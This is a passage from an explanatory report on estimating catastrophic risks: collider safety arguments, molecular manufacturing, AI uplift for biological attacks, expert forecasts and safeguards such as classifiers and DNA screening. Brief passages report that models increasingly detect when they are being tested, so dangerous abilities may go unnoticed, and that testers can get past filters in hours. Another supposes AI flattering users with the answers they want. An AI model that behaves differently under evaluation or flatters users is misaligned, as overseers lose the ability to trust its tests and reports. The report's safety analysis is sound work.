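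A new particle created by a cosmic ray would usually be moving very fast and might pass straight through the Earth, whereas a collider could create one slow enough to stay. Ellis and colleagues dealt with this difference by looking at white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are so dense that they would stop even fast-moving black holes. If such black holes were dangerous, these stars would not have reached the ages that astronomers observe. Ellis and colleagues concluded that the LHC posed no conceivable threat, and the machine has been producing high-energy collisions since 2010.

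Physicists did not publish a probability of disaster, but one of the reviewers, Michelangelo Mangano, spoke at a conference of odds below 1 in 10 to the power of 40, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). An estimate that small is unreliable because the chance of a mistake in the reasoning behind it must be far larger.

### When the calculation may be wrong

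Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out what follows from this. A safety report gives the probability of a disaster if its argument is sound. The actual probability also has to include the possibility that the argument is flawed:

P(disaster) = P(disaster if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose a report puts the risk of a disaster at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of disaster if it is. The possibility of a flawed argument then adds a risk of one in a million, so the real risk is about a thousand times what the report claims. The correction hardly matters for everyday risks, where it might change 10% to 10.001%.

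A one in a thousand chance of a serious flaw is probably optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal were scrutinized as closely as the leading ones. Physicists may make fewer errors, but in 1954 American scientists expected a nuclear test in the Pacific to yield 4 to 8 megatons, and it yielded 15 because their model had left out an important reaction. Fallout hit a Japanese fishing boat and killed one of the crew. The scientists made this error even though they understood the underlying theory and knew how high the stakes were.

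RHIC's safety case also had a gap. An influential study put the risk from strangelets at less than two in a billion for each year of operation, after about 30 steps of reasoning. If each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the reported risk. Five years after RHIC began running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because even if collisions did destroy planets, anyone able to ask the question would be living on one that had survived by luck.

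Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this and got an even lower risk, less than one in a trillion per year. A flawed argument can therefore have a true conclusion. The hardest number to estimate in the equation is the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed, and Ord and colleagues admit that nobody has much idea what it is. To show why it matters, they suppose society will accept up to 1,000 expected deaths from running the LHC. With 6.5 billion people alive, the total risk would have to be below about one in 6.5 million. Even if the safety argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought assuming such a low number without giving reasons would be overconfident.

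The LHC's defenders can answer that they gave several reasons. Black holes should evaporate almost at once. If they don't, they should carry an electric charge, so those made by cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth long ago, and the Earth is still here. If that is wrong too, the survival of the dense stars still shows that the black holes are harmless. Ord and colleagues praise this approach because every argument would have to fail before there was any danger, but they didn't think it should settle the question.

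Some critics object that the same reasoning would forbid almost anything, since no one can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. Ord and colleagues reply that there is no known way a dropped pencil could do so, and that not dropping it is just as likely to cause a disaster. They accept that their argument might be wrong, but even a 10% chance that it is right would raise the one-in-a-billion estimate to about one in ten million.

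Rough estimates of this kind are uncomfortable to act on. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends using them when a decision can't wait, because doing nothing is also a choice. It compares this to the situation of the engineers who, in 1986, had no large statistical trials to support their warning against launching the space shuttle *Challenger*.

### Building with single atoms

Atomically precise manufacturing means building objects by putting individual atoms or molecules exactly where a design requires them. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler wrote that tiny machines might make almost anything cheaply, including copies of themselves. He warned that runaway copies could consume the living world, a scenario that became known as "grey goo".

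The Nobel Prize-winning chemist Richard Smalley argued in 2001 that such machines were impossible. He said a molecular robot's fingers would be too fat to handle single atoms in so small a space, and that the atoms would stick to them. Drexler replied that his designs did not need such fingers, and that living cells already build proteins with molecular machines. They argued in print until 2003 without agreeing. In 2004 Drexler and Chris Phoenix wrote that useful factories would not need machines that copy themselves in the wild, so a grey goo accident should be easy to avoid. They were more concerned about deliberate misuse, such as a state quickly making large numbers of new weapons. A National Academies review in 2006 found that nobody could reliably predict what the technology would eventually be able to do.

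In 1981 Drexler proposed designing new proteins as a first step towards molecular machines, and AI models for biological design can now do some of this. But a protein that folds correctly in a test tube is still very far from a small factory that can build whatever its owner wants. If such a factory were ever built, it might weaken the material barrier that makes nuclear weapons so different from biological ones, because it could make its own equipment.

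The evidence for these dangers is far weaker than the evidence for biological ones. Natural pandemics have killed millions of people, laboratory accidents have happened, and AI models have designed working viruses that infect bacteria. Nobody has shown that a collider could harm the Earth or that a general-purpose molecular factory can exist. This is a good reason to spend much more on biological defence than on protection from unknown physics, but a weaker reason to stop checking particular experiments, since checks are inexpensive relative to the harm they might prevent.

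### Whether AI could check the calculations

AI could uncover new dangers sooner by proposing theories and experiments that people would not have thought of for decades. In most of high-energy physics, the machines needed to test such ideas take years to design and build, which leaves time for a review. An idea that a small laboratory could test in a few weeks would be more worrying, because it might get no review at all.

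AI could also improve the reviews. Ord and colleagues divide possible flaws in a safety argument into errors of calculation, of the model and of the underlying theory. They consider independent replication the most effective remedy for many of these errors. AI systems could repeat a long calculation in many ways with little effort. For some arguments, they could also write proofs that a computer can check, as they did for several famous mathematical problems in 2026.

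Checking a proof can confirm that its conclusion follows from its assumptions, but not that the assumptions describe the world. The 1954 bomb test went wrong because the physicists had left out a reaction, and a perfect calculation from the same assumptions would have left it out too. An AI reviewer might help by searching for such omissions, but it would help less when the theory itself is incomplete. In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old. More careful arithmetic would not have corrected his estimate, which he made before the discovery that radioactivity helps to heat the Earth.

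Checks add much less when they share the same weakness. If two independent arguments each have a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. If two copies of one AI model tend to make the same mistakes, the chance that both are wrong may stay close to one in a thousand. Reviewers would do better to use different AI models alongside people who work from different assumptions, and to ask some of them to argue that the experiment is dangerous. Ord and colleagues warn that people who want a particular answer tend to build scientific models that produce it, and an AI system that tends to give users the answers they want could make this worse.

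## Estimating how much AI raises the probability of harm

The physicists who reviewed colliders only had to work out how nature behaves. Estimating the risk of a biological attack also requires guessing what people will choose to do and whether others will stop them. Benchmarks and uplift trials provide almost no evidence about either. Several researchers have still tried to estimate the yearly probability of catastrophe from what is known about AI's abilities.

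### Why capability is not risk

For a deliberate attack to cause mass harm, someone has to want to cause it (W), make an attempt (A) and succeed (S), and the defences that could have contained the damage have to fail (F). For one potential attacker in one year, the probability of harm is the product of four probabilities:

P(harm) = P(W) × P(A | W) × P(S | A) × P(F | S)

The vertical bar means "given", so P(A | W) is the probability that a person who wants to cause mass harm tries to. The risk to society is roughly the sum of these products over everyone in the world, as long as each person's probability is small.

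Uplift trials provide evidence about only part of P(S | A), because they test separate tasks under good conditions. The risk doubles if AI doubles P(S | A) and changes nothing else, but it stays at zero if nobody wants to attack, however capable the AI is. The same advance in AI therefore adds much more risk when there are many willing attackers and weak defences than when there are few attackers and strong defences.

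The added risk also depends on whom the AI helps. Most people who learn biology from a chatbot would never hurt anyone, so helping them adds almost nothing to the risk. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* raises the question of whether a typical American mass shooter, who has no particular expertise or resources, would choose a biological weapon over a gun if he had the chance. If most violent people would stick with guns, even a large uplift for novices might raise the risk only slightly. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) cites estimates that about 30,000 people already have the skills and access to materials that an attack would require. Almost none of them can ever have tried, so very few people with the ability must be willing to attack.

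The four terms can affect one another. A person who expects to fail may never try, so AI could increase the number of attempts by making success seem more likely, even if its advice is poor. A would-be attacker might overestimate AI, as participants without access to it did in the Active Site trial. AI could also reduce the last term, for example by helping health officials notice an outbreak sooner. A full estimate would have to include the attempts AI encourages and the defences it improves, and no trial has measured either.

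Accidents need a separate calculation because nobody intends the harm. It replaces the first three terms with the number of hazardous experiments and the chance of a mistake in each one.

### What experts expect

The largest study of expert opinion on the subject is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. The institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions on many subjects. Most of the experts had doctorates, and 59% said they had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. The institute asked both groups for the probability that people would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000, and then how their answers would change if AI models had particular abilities.

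The median expert put the risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Some other abilities in the survey raised the forecast by a similar amount, and the superforecasters gave similar answers.

If the risk is p every year, the probability of at least one such epidemic in ten years is 1 − (1 − p)^10. A yearly risk of 0.3% becomes about 3% over a decade, and 1.5% becomes about 14%. The experts' forecast went from roughly one such epidemic every 330 years to one every 67. The conversion assumes a constant yearly risk, but the experts made forecasts only for 2028. If the risk climbed steadily from 0.3% to 1.5% over the decade, the ten-year figure would be about 9%.

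The institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had matched the top virologists by April 2025. Most participants had thought AI would not do so until after 2030. Taken literally, their forecasts imply that the median expert should then have put the risk for 2028 at 1.5%.

This literal reading may be wrong. Someone who expects a test result in the 2030s may picture it arriving together with many other advances, such as AI that can guide a beginner through months of laboratory work. If the result comes years early without those advances, it is a weaker sign of danger than the forecaster assumed. A second survey gives this explanation some support. Months after o3 had passed the test, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a new group about 2028, and the median answer was again 0.3%. If experts generally believed that this score meant a fivefold increase in risk, the second median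 should have been higher, although the two groups may have differed in their opinions and some of the second group may not have known about o3's result.

In another scenario, AI enabled half of all non-experts to make a known virus. The experts' median forecast was 1.25%, but it fell to 0.4% if AI companies also prevented users from bypassing their safeguards and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to check customers and orders. The experts therefore thought that these measures could prevent most of the added risk. The 1.5% forecast comes from a different scenario, although people often quote it with the 0.4%.

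### How well forecasters predicted the novice trial

A forecast of rare epidemics would take a very long time to check, but predictions of a trial's result are much easier to check. Before anyone knew the outcome of the Active Site trial, the institute therefore asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict it. As a group, they greatly overestimated the participants' success, especially that of the novices with AI.

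The virologists, who knew the most about the work, made the largest errors. Their median predictions were that 30% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would complete the core tasks, while the actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%. The superforecasters predicted 8% and 16%, and the biosecurity experts' predictions fell between those of the other two groups. Because each group of forecasters was so small, the institute warns against drawing firm conclusions about which kind of expert is better at forecasting.

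Experts expected AI to take years longer than it did to match top virologists on the benchmark, but they also expected it to help novices in the laboratory trial far more than it did. Both errors make sense if a high test score leads to less practical help than experts had assumed.

The institute asked the same 77 people for the probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028, accidental or deliberate, that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. The median answer was 0.3%, but estimates varied widely. A quarter of the group put the probability at 0.005% or less, and a quarter put it at 1% or more. If the yearly risk stayed constant for ten years, those two figures would become about 0.05% and nearly 10%.

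Sixty-five of the 77 answered again after they had learned the trial's result. Thirty left their estimate of the outbreak risk unchanged, 26 lowered it and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The 15 people who had predicted the trial most accurately went from 0.18% to 0.10%. Their accuracy is a reason to take them a little more seriously, but skill at predicting how novices do in a laboratory may not carry over to predicting epidemics. It is reasonable that the estimates changed little, since the trial was evidence about only one term in the equation.

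The institute also asked forecasters how they would estimate the risk if a repeat of the trial with newer models gave a more worrying result. If 25% of novices with AI completed the core tasks and 5% of those without it did, the median estimate of the outbreak risk would be 0.7%. If half of the novices with AI succeeded, it would be 1.3%. The forecasters therefore expected a fivefold rise in novices' success to roughly double the risk and a tenfold rise to roughly quadruple it.

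These answers roughly fit a simple calculation. Suppose a third of the 0.3% risk comes from novices like the trial's participants and rises in proportion to their success rate, while the other 0.2% comes from trained scientists, governments and laboratory accidents and stays the same. A fivefold rise in novices' success would then bring the total to 0.2% + 5 × 0.1% = 0.7%, and a tenfold rise would bring it to 1.2%. The institute didn't ask whether the forecasters had reasoned this way, but their answers suggest that they saw novices as a minor part of the danger today and a larger part if AI becomes much better at teaching them.

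The forecasters did not expect that to happen soon. After seeing the result, the median forecaster predicted that 7% of the AI group would succeed in a repeat of the trial in 2026 and 11% in 2030. Those predictions may be too low, given how far the earlier experts underestimated progress on the virology test.

### A model of lone attackers

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, by GovAI researcher Righetti (2025), builds an estimate from stated assumptions. A critic can therefore say which assumption is wrong, which isn't possible when a forecaster gives a number without explaining it. The estimate covers only "lone wolf" attacks, in which an individual or a very small group tries to start an epidemic. Accidents, attacks by governments and weapons that don't spread from person to person would need separate estimates.

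Righetti's model combines past cases of bioterrorism, comparisons with other rare events, expert interviews and a forecasting survey. Righetti estimates that without further help from AI, the probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker is 0.15% a year. If AI crossed two thresholds and nobody added safeguards, the probability would rise to 1.0% a year. AI would cross the first threshold if a randomised trial found that it enabled an additional 10% of people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics to make a known virus. It would cross the second if a panel of experts judged attack plans written with its help to be satisfactory.

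No published trial has found an effect like the first, and the core tasks in the Active Site trial covered only part of what Righetti's threshold would require. The 1.0% is therefore an estimate of the risk in a possible future, not the risk from the models in that trial.

Righetti calculates that the increase would cause 12,000 additional expected deaths a year. "Expected" deaths are the probability of an event multiplied by the number of people it would kill. Since the probability rises by 0.85 percentage points, the headline implies a death toll for each epidemic of:

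12,000 ÷ 0.0085 ≈ 1.4 million

The figure of 12,000 is an average over many years, not the number of deaths in a typical year. At a yearly risk of 1.0%, about 99 years in 100 would have no deaths from this cause, and in the other year more than a million people might die.

The implied toll is lower than Righetti's own estimate of 2.5 million deaths in a single epidemic (90% range 100,000 to 10 million). Multiplying 2.5 million by 0.85% gives about 21,000 extra deaths a year instead of 12,000. The difference probably arises because Righetti ran a simulation that repeatedly picked a value for each uncertain number, then reported the middle result. When some of the ranges are lopsided, that result can differ a good deal from the product of the central estimates.

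### How far the answer can move

Extra expected deaths are the rise in probability multiplied by the deaths per epidemic, so it is easy to see how other values would change the headline:

| Case | Yearly probability without and with AI | Deaths per epidemic | Extra expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti's headline | 0.15% and 1.0% | 1.4 million (implied) | 12,000 |
| Smallest epidemic in Righetti's range | 0.15% and 1.0% | 100,000 | 850 |
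| Largest epidemic in Righetti's range | 0.15% and 1.0% | 10 million | 85,000 |
| AI only doubles the probability | 0.15% and 0.3% | 1.4 million | 2,100 |
| Low end of both probabilities | 0.02% and 0.15% | 1.4 million | 1,800 |
| High end of both probabilities | 1.4% and 13% | 1.4 million | 160,000 |
| Outside reviewers' middle estimates | 0.1% and 0.6% | 1.2 million (implied) | 6,000 |

The highest result is nearly 200 times the lowest, though the table changes only one or two numbers at a time. Combining a small epidemic with a low probability, or a large epidemic with a high one, would give results far outside this range.

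Righetti's ranges for the two probabilities overlap. The high end without AI, 1.4%, is above the middle estimate with AI, 1.0%. The overlap doesn't imply that AI might make no difference in the model, because both probabilities depend on many of the same uncertain assumptions. If willing attackers were ten times rarer than Righetti assumes, both probabilities would be ten times lower, and AI would still increase the risk about sevenfold. The model is therefore more informative about how much AI might multiply the risk than about how large the risk is.

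Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. Their middle estimate was that expected deaths would rise from 2,000 to 8,000 a year, an increase half as large as Righetti's. The difference affects one of the report's conclusions, though it would be minor in most discussions of a risk this uncertain. Righetti values 12,000 deaths at about $100 billion, or a little over $8 million each, and points out that OpenAI's safety framework counts $100 billion in damage as severe harm. At the same value per death, the reviewers' 6,000 deaths come to about $50 billion. A company that relied on such a threshold could reach opposite decisions depending on whose estimates it used.

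The middle estimate may also be the wrong one to act on. Righetti's middle estimate of expected deaths with AI is 14,000 a year, in a range from 1,200 to 305,000. If the uncertainty is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, so that a tenth of the middle value is as likely as ten times it, the average is nearly 60,000. A government that wanted to save the most lives on average would use that average. But most of the difference between it and the middle estimate comes from the worst cases, which have the least evidence behind them. The problem is worse in Righetti's most pessimistic scenario, in which AI also helps attackers find new viruses. The middle estimate there is 50,000 deaths a year, and the range extends to almost a million.

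We can't tell from history which of these numbers is right. No lone attacker has ever started an epidemic, but the chance of going 50 years without such an attack would be 93% if the yearly risk were 0.15%, and about 60% if it were 1.0%. A long period without an attack therefore rules out very high estimates but does little to distinguish between moderate ones.

The Forecasting Research Institute's experts expected a fivefold increase in risk and Righetti a sevenfold one, but these estimates only weakly support each other because the two studies share some of their evidence. The institute helped Righetti run a forecasting survey, and both projects relied on the judgement of biosecurity specialists, who form a fairly small community. The institute also defined the event much more broadly, so the two baselines measure different things.

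### Misuse that companies and security services have seen

Most of the evidence so far concerns what people could do with AI. AI companies can also look at what their users do, which may give some idea of who is interested in dangerous work. In the biological part of its September 2026 misuse report, Anthropic described five cases of people using Claude for research that could support the development of biological weapons. It said that, as far as it knew, no private company had published such evidence before.

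Anthropic did not claim that the scientists intended harm. It withheld the names of their institutions and countries because identifying the scientists could endanger them. All five cases involved dual-use research that might equally have led to medicines, vaccines or a better understanding of disease. The company was concerned by the combination of the work's subject, signs that some of it had links to governments or militaries, and users' efforts to conceal what they were doing.

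Across all the dual-use work Anthropic found, Claude's help ranged from organising documents to real contributions to research. In one case, Anthropic judged that the help was mainly clerical and that a more capable model would have provided much more. It concluded that the cases were evidence of substantial dual-use research by state actors, which it considers a concern, and "not of the imminence of biological threats".

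Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity that it associated with the institutions of adversarial states. It found about 35 separate research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science, though some had notable dual-use potential. This gives a little context for the five cases, but calculating a rate of misuse would require knowing which projects, if any, had a harmful purpose.

It may be impossible to learn from chatbot conversations how much AI raises the probability of harm. Anthropic notes that people who announce their bad intentions are usually not very sophisticated, while a capable state programme would make its requests look like normal research. The scientists themselves may not know the purpose of their work. Thousands of people worked for Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, and most believed they were doing basic or defensive research.

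The five cases therefore leave the first term of the equation almost as uncertain as before. They show that scientists with state support want to use leading American models for dual-use biology. These scientists are very different from the lone attackers in Righetti's model, and they already have training, colleagues and laboratories. The novice trials and an estimate of lone-wolf terrorism therefore cannot show whether AI adds to the risk from state-supported programmes.

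Security services have better information about intent. On 13 October 2026 Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, gave his annual threat speech. According to Reuters' *Factbox-MI5 chief lists Iran, Russia, AI and terrorists among threats to UK* (2026), he said the greatest concern about AI misuse was that terrorists might develop biological weapons or even create new pathogens. MI5 had already caught potential attackers using AI to try to improve their reconnaissance and methods of attack.

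EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026) reports that McCallum also said the outcome he feared had not yet happened. MI5 has evidence that some people who want to kill use AI, and a separate concern that such people might one day use it for biology. The evidence makes the concern more plausible, but it doesn't show how many of them would choose a biological weapon over the simpler methods they were researching. McCallum did not attach a probability to his warning.

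The warning is still useful evidence because MI5 can see things that academic forecasters can't, such as what suspects have searched for and discussed. Outsiders have to take the warning largely on trust, though, and a security service has reasons to emphasise dangers. In 2026 MI5 set up an AI Threat Assessment Centre, which draws on the AI Security Institute and other agencies. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Unpacking MI5’s Warning on a ‘New Era’ of Security Threats* (2026) welcomes the centre as a sensible response to fast-changing threats. The centre could also help estimate the risk, since it brings together people who study what AI can do and people who study who might misuse it.

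### What critics say about the estimates

The best-known criticism of the evidence comes from Peppin and colleagues, who work at universities, research institutes and AI companies. In December 2024 they reviewed the published research on whether chatbots and biological design models increase biological risk. They found this research to be at an early stage, often speculative, and limited in its methods and transparency. They concluded that it did not support the popular concern about the models available then.

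Some of their objections were about the design of the early studies. One widely cited project had concluded that chatbots would make dangerous pathogens widely accessible, but it had no comparison group that used only the internet. Anthropic had reported "minor uplift" from an early model without giving enough detail for outsiders to judge whether the result was statistically significant. The studies that did make a comparison had small samples, and most of them involved the same contractor.

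The Active Site trial has since addressed part of this criticism, and Anthropic's planning trials with newer models have found large benefits. Peppin and colleagues' conclusion that AI models posed no immediate risk therefore can't be assumed to hold for the models of 2026. They expected this, and wrote that dismissing the possibility of future risk would be irresponsible.

Their main objection has held up better. They argued that researchers were concentrating on access to information, which is only one part of what an attacker would need, and they wanted "whole-chain" analysis of how AI affects every stage from intention to harm. They knew of no study that had measured how better information from a chatbot changed the chances of success at the later stages. Even the best trials since then have covered only a few more stages. Righetti's model does include the whole chain, but it fills most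 of the gaps in the evidence with expert judgement.

Peppin and colleagues also noticed that papers on AI safety and papers on biological risk management rarely cited each other. If they are right, AI researchers may have overlooked decades of experience with laboratory failures and struggling weapons programmes. But the virologists' poor predictions of the Active Site trial show that specialists in biology can also be wrong.

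*AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) addresses the same problem with much more material. Turner, who has spent about 15 years working in or near biodefence, drew on hundreds of papers to review what biosecurity tests of AI measure and how far those measurements are from an estimate of real-world risk. The virology test in the institute's first study illustrates this gap. A single score on the test was enough to raise the median forecast fivefold, yet novices with access to models that could achieve that score did no better on the core laboratory tasks than novices without it.

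A benchmark can also understate the danger, for instance by omitting what an agent can do with specialised tools, so none of this shows that the risk is low. Peppin and colleagues themselves recommended paying more attention to specialised biological models, which forecasts about chatbots and novices mostly leave out.

There is also an older dispute about whether to quantify the risk of terrorism at all. Attacks are rare, and attackers, unlike faulty machines, change their plans in response to defences. Righetti acknowledges that experts can reach vastly different conclusions from similar models, citing Matthew Bunn and John Mueller, two analysts of nuclear terrorism. Many specialists therefore recommend simple models, a wide range of expert opinion, and a written account of the threat alongside the figures.

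When people don't give a number, even a poor one, they often describe the risk in vague phrases. Righetti cites a complaint that much of the literature on terrorism consists of predictions too imprecise to be proved wrong. Two people who both call the risk "serious" may be thinking of probabilities that differ by a factor of 100, and they won't discover this unless they write the numbers down. The numbers are more useful for finding such disagreements than for deciding whether the risk is 0.6% or 1.0%.

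Better evidence will come slowly, partly for ethical reasons. A study of the whole chain from intention to harm would amount to rehearsing an attack, so researchers have to test parts of it separately with harmless substitutes and then judge how the parts fit together. In the meantime, governments and companies have to decide on safeguards based on both their cost and the size of the risk. An expensive restriction on medical research would need a much firmer estimate to justify it than a cheap measure, which would be worth having if it prevented even a tenth of Righetti's 12,000 extra deaths.

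## Safeguards on models, materials and research

Governments and companies can act against the risk AI adds without knowing its exact size. Someone using AI to start an epidemic would need a capable model, physical materials and a population with weak defences, and safeguards can target any of these. *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026) describes nine measures that RAND proposed in August 2026. The measures involve restricting access to sensitive information and materials, monitoring for signs of misuse, and deterring attackers by making an attack less likely to succeed. Dettman, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) write in *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development and Use* that this practical work has lagged behind the testing of models.

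### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer has committed to adopt stronger safeguards. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated frameworks with such thresholds in 2025. A threshold doesn't stop anyone by itself, but it makes a company decide how it will respond before it has a finished model and a launch date to protect.

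The company that sets the threshold for dangerous abilities in a model usually also runs the tests and judges the results. Bengio and colleagues say that models now more often detect when they are being tested, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed until after release.

Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, thinks companies have also focused on the wrong people. He told Wiblin (2026) that most tests and frameworks concentrate on novices, partly because undergraduates are cheap and easy to recruit. But he said the evidence that AI helps is stronger for people with PhDs. A company that checks only whether a model helps novices could miss that it helps trained biologists much more.

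### Refusals and filters

When a model reaches a threshold, its developer usually restricts what the model will discuss. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and add classifiers that monitor conversations and block harmful answers. These safeguards mainly limit the spread of expertise, though they also affect experts who use a general-purpose model to run design tools.

Filters have improved. According to Moulange, the best testers at Britain's AI Security Institute now need hours rather than minutes to get past the safeguards on leading models. Most novices would presumably need much longer, but a few hours of work won't deter a determined group.

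Amodei has put the cost of classifiers at close to 5% of the computing cost of running some models. The larger burden may fall on scientists, because a filter has no way to detect why someone is asking a question, and a vaccine researcher may ask much the same things as someone who wants to make a virus more dangerous. In August 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had designed proteins that attach to 14 chosen targets, an important step in developing drugs. But Owens reports that the company does not offer protein design and some other biological research abilities to general users of its most capable model.

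In November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models, its most capable, until its misuse classifiers improve. He wrote that the classifiers "were not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The pause suggests that Anthropic's models had become too capable for its classifiers, but these also cover other kinds of misuse, such as hacking, so the pause isn't evidence about biology alone.

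The pause is voluntary, and Anthropic will decide when its filters are good enough. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) hopes that other companies will copy steps like this. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that those companies then take more interest in those practices. This may work among companies that compete for the same staff, but it puts no pressure on a developer elsewhere that doesn't compete for them.

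### Access for vetted scientists

A filter that treats everyone alike must either block some legitimate scientists or help some attackers. Under vetted access, a developer checks who users are and lifts some restrictions for those it trusts. Moulange wants researchers in biological defence to get new models before the public does, including versions without the usual safeguards. Early access could give defenders a head start on vaccines and disease monitoring. He suggests governments use their existing security clearances instead of building a new vetting system.

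Vetting addresses the danger of giving experts stronger tools by controlling which experts get them. But it could easily exclude good scientists, because researchers at small companies or in countries with few recognised institutions have a harder time proving who they are than those at large American universities.

Credentials also show expertise better than they show intent. The main suspect in the deadly 2001 letter attacks in the United States was a leading scientist at a government biodefence laboratory, though nobody conclusively proved the case. According to Bettelheim and Owens, Anthropic concluded after its five biological misuse cases that developers would need information about users' accounts and institutions, and some records of what users did. Such records help a company notice when a vetted user does something unexpected, but drug companies may not want an AI developer to store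 their unpublished research.

### Leaving dangerous data out of training

Leaving sensitive data out of training could limit both the information people get from a chatbot and the designs they get from a design model. Unlike a filter, this still offers some protection after people download the model. The drawback, as with the proposed controls on biological data, is that the same data may be useful for medicine.

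Moulange considers this the most promising safeguard for open-weight models, but he doesn't expect it to last. He estimates that undoing it would now take hundreds of thousands of dollars' worth of computing. If computing becomes ten times as effective each year, as he assumes, a cost of $300,000 would fall to $30,000 after one year and $3,000 after two. He wants specialists to spend 12 months trying to build the best possible safeguards for open-weight models. If they fail, he thinks funders should put the money into other defences.

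### Why controls on models are only as strong as the weakest developer

A company that runs a model on its own computers can filter conversations, ban users and fix weaknesses. It loses these powers over an open-weight model, and users who alter the model can easily undo its training to refuse dangerous requests. Restrictions on chatbots also barely apply to specialised biological tools, most of which are already open.

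Differences between companies' safeguards cause a similar problem. An attacker needs only one model that is capable enough and has weak safeguards. If five companies have excellent filters and a sixth has an equally capable model with none, the five filters protect the public much less than their test results suggest.

Strong safeguards at the leading companies still delay access to the newest abilities until other developers catch up. That delay may be only months, as it was with AlphaFold 3, while developing a new vaccine or changing building standards can take years. Governments could restrict the release of open-weight models, but this would take useful tools away from scientists who need to inspect a model, adapt it or run it on confidential data.

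### Screening DNA orders

Controls on materials can apply whether someone got an idea from a chatbot, a design model or a textbook. Biologists often order synthetic DNA from specialist companies, and some make it in their own laboratory with a benchtop machine. A supplier that screens orders compares each requested sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins, checks who the customer is, and holds or reports anything suspicious.

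On 5 November 2026 the White House made DNA screening a condition of federal funding for the life sciences. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, funded researchers will have to buy synthetic DNA and benchtop DNA synthesisers from certified suppliers. The suppliers must use NIST-verified screening software, check their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The synthesisers must not run jobs that the software hasn't authorised. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and remain ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution.

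The policy takes full effect in October 2027. It doesn't cover private buyers, and a future president could change it. NTI wants Congress to combine two bipartisan bills that would extend screening to every supplier. It also wants NIST to test screening software against AI-designed sequences, which may look less like known pathogens.

*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese news report, quotes several American biosecurity experts on the new US rules on synthetic DNA. Drew Endy of Stanford welcomes the change from voluntary to verified screening but doubts that NIST will have enough money to do so much work in a short time. Kevin Esvelt of MIT expects the rules to make misuse harder but also to give universities' biosafety officers much more work. Screening could also delay ordinary research, since scientists in many fields use synthetic DNA.

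In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) set goals for 2030 that take account of these costs. They want more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests, while legitimate customers can still buy DNA cheaply and easily. They also want attackers to be unable to tell which suppliers might let an order through.

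Controls on materials still matter when controls on models fail. Suppose, for illustration, that filters stop 90% of people who seek dangerous help from AI, and DNA screening stops 70% of those who get past the filters. Three in 100 would get through both. If an equally capable model with no filters became available, 30 in 100 would get through, ten times as many, but screening would still stop the other 70. This calculation assumes that the two safeguards fail independently, but a skilled attacker might be good at getting past both.

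*Building Resilience Against Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Biological Threats*, by Attal-Juncqua, Tarangelo and colleagues, reports that a RAND workshop reached a similar conclusion. The participants considered how individual measures could fail and recommended using a varied set rather than relying on one.

### Oversight of dangerous experiments

Filters and screening flag suspicious users and orders. Oversight of research examines the experiment itself, so it can also reduce accidents and stop honest scientists from producing knowledge that someone else might misuse. The American policy of July 2026 takes this approach.

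Reviewers can't easily show how many accidents they have prevented, but scientists can point to experiments the rules delayed. Oversight also covers only work that officials know about. The Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming American Biosecurity* (2026) argues that the American system is structurally incapable of detecting and responding to some classes of threat because its tools have not kept up with technology.

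AI also makes it harder to time reviews. The July policy exempts most computational biology from paperwork and requires a check only when an accident becomes possible. But a design can be copied and sent abroad before any review begins.

### Vaccines, clean air and early warning

Defences against disease reduce the harm from an epidemic whatever its cause, including accidents and natural outbreaks. Some can also stop a small outbreak from becoming an epidemic.

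If each infected person infected three others, one case would lead to about 59,000 new infections in the tenth round of transmission. If cleaner indoor air and protective masks halved transmission, that round would bring only about 58. Several modest measures can achieve even more together. If clean air cut transmission by 40% and a vaccine cut the remainder by 40%, each person would infect about 1.1 others instead of three, and the outbreak would barely grow.

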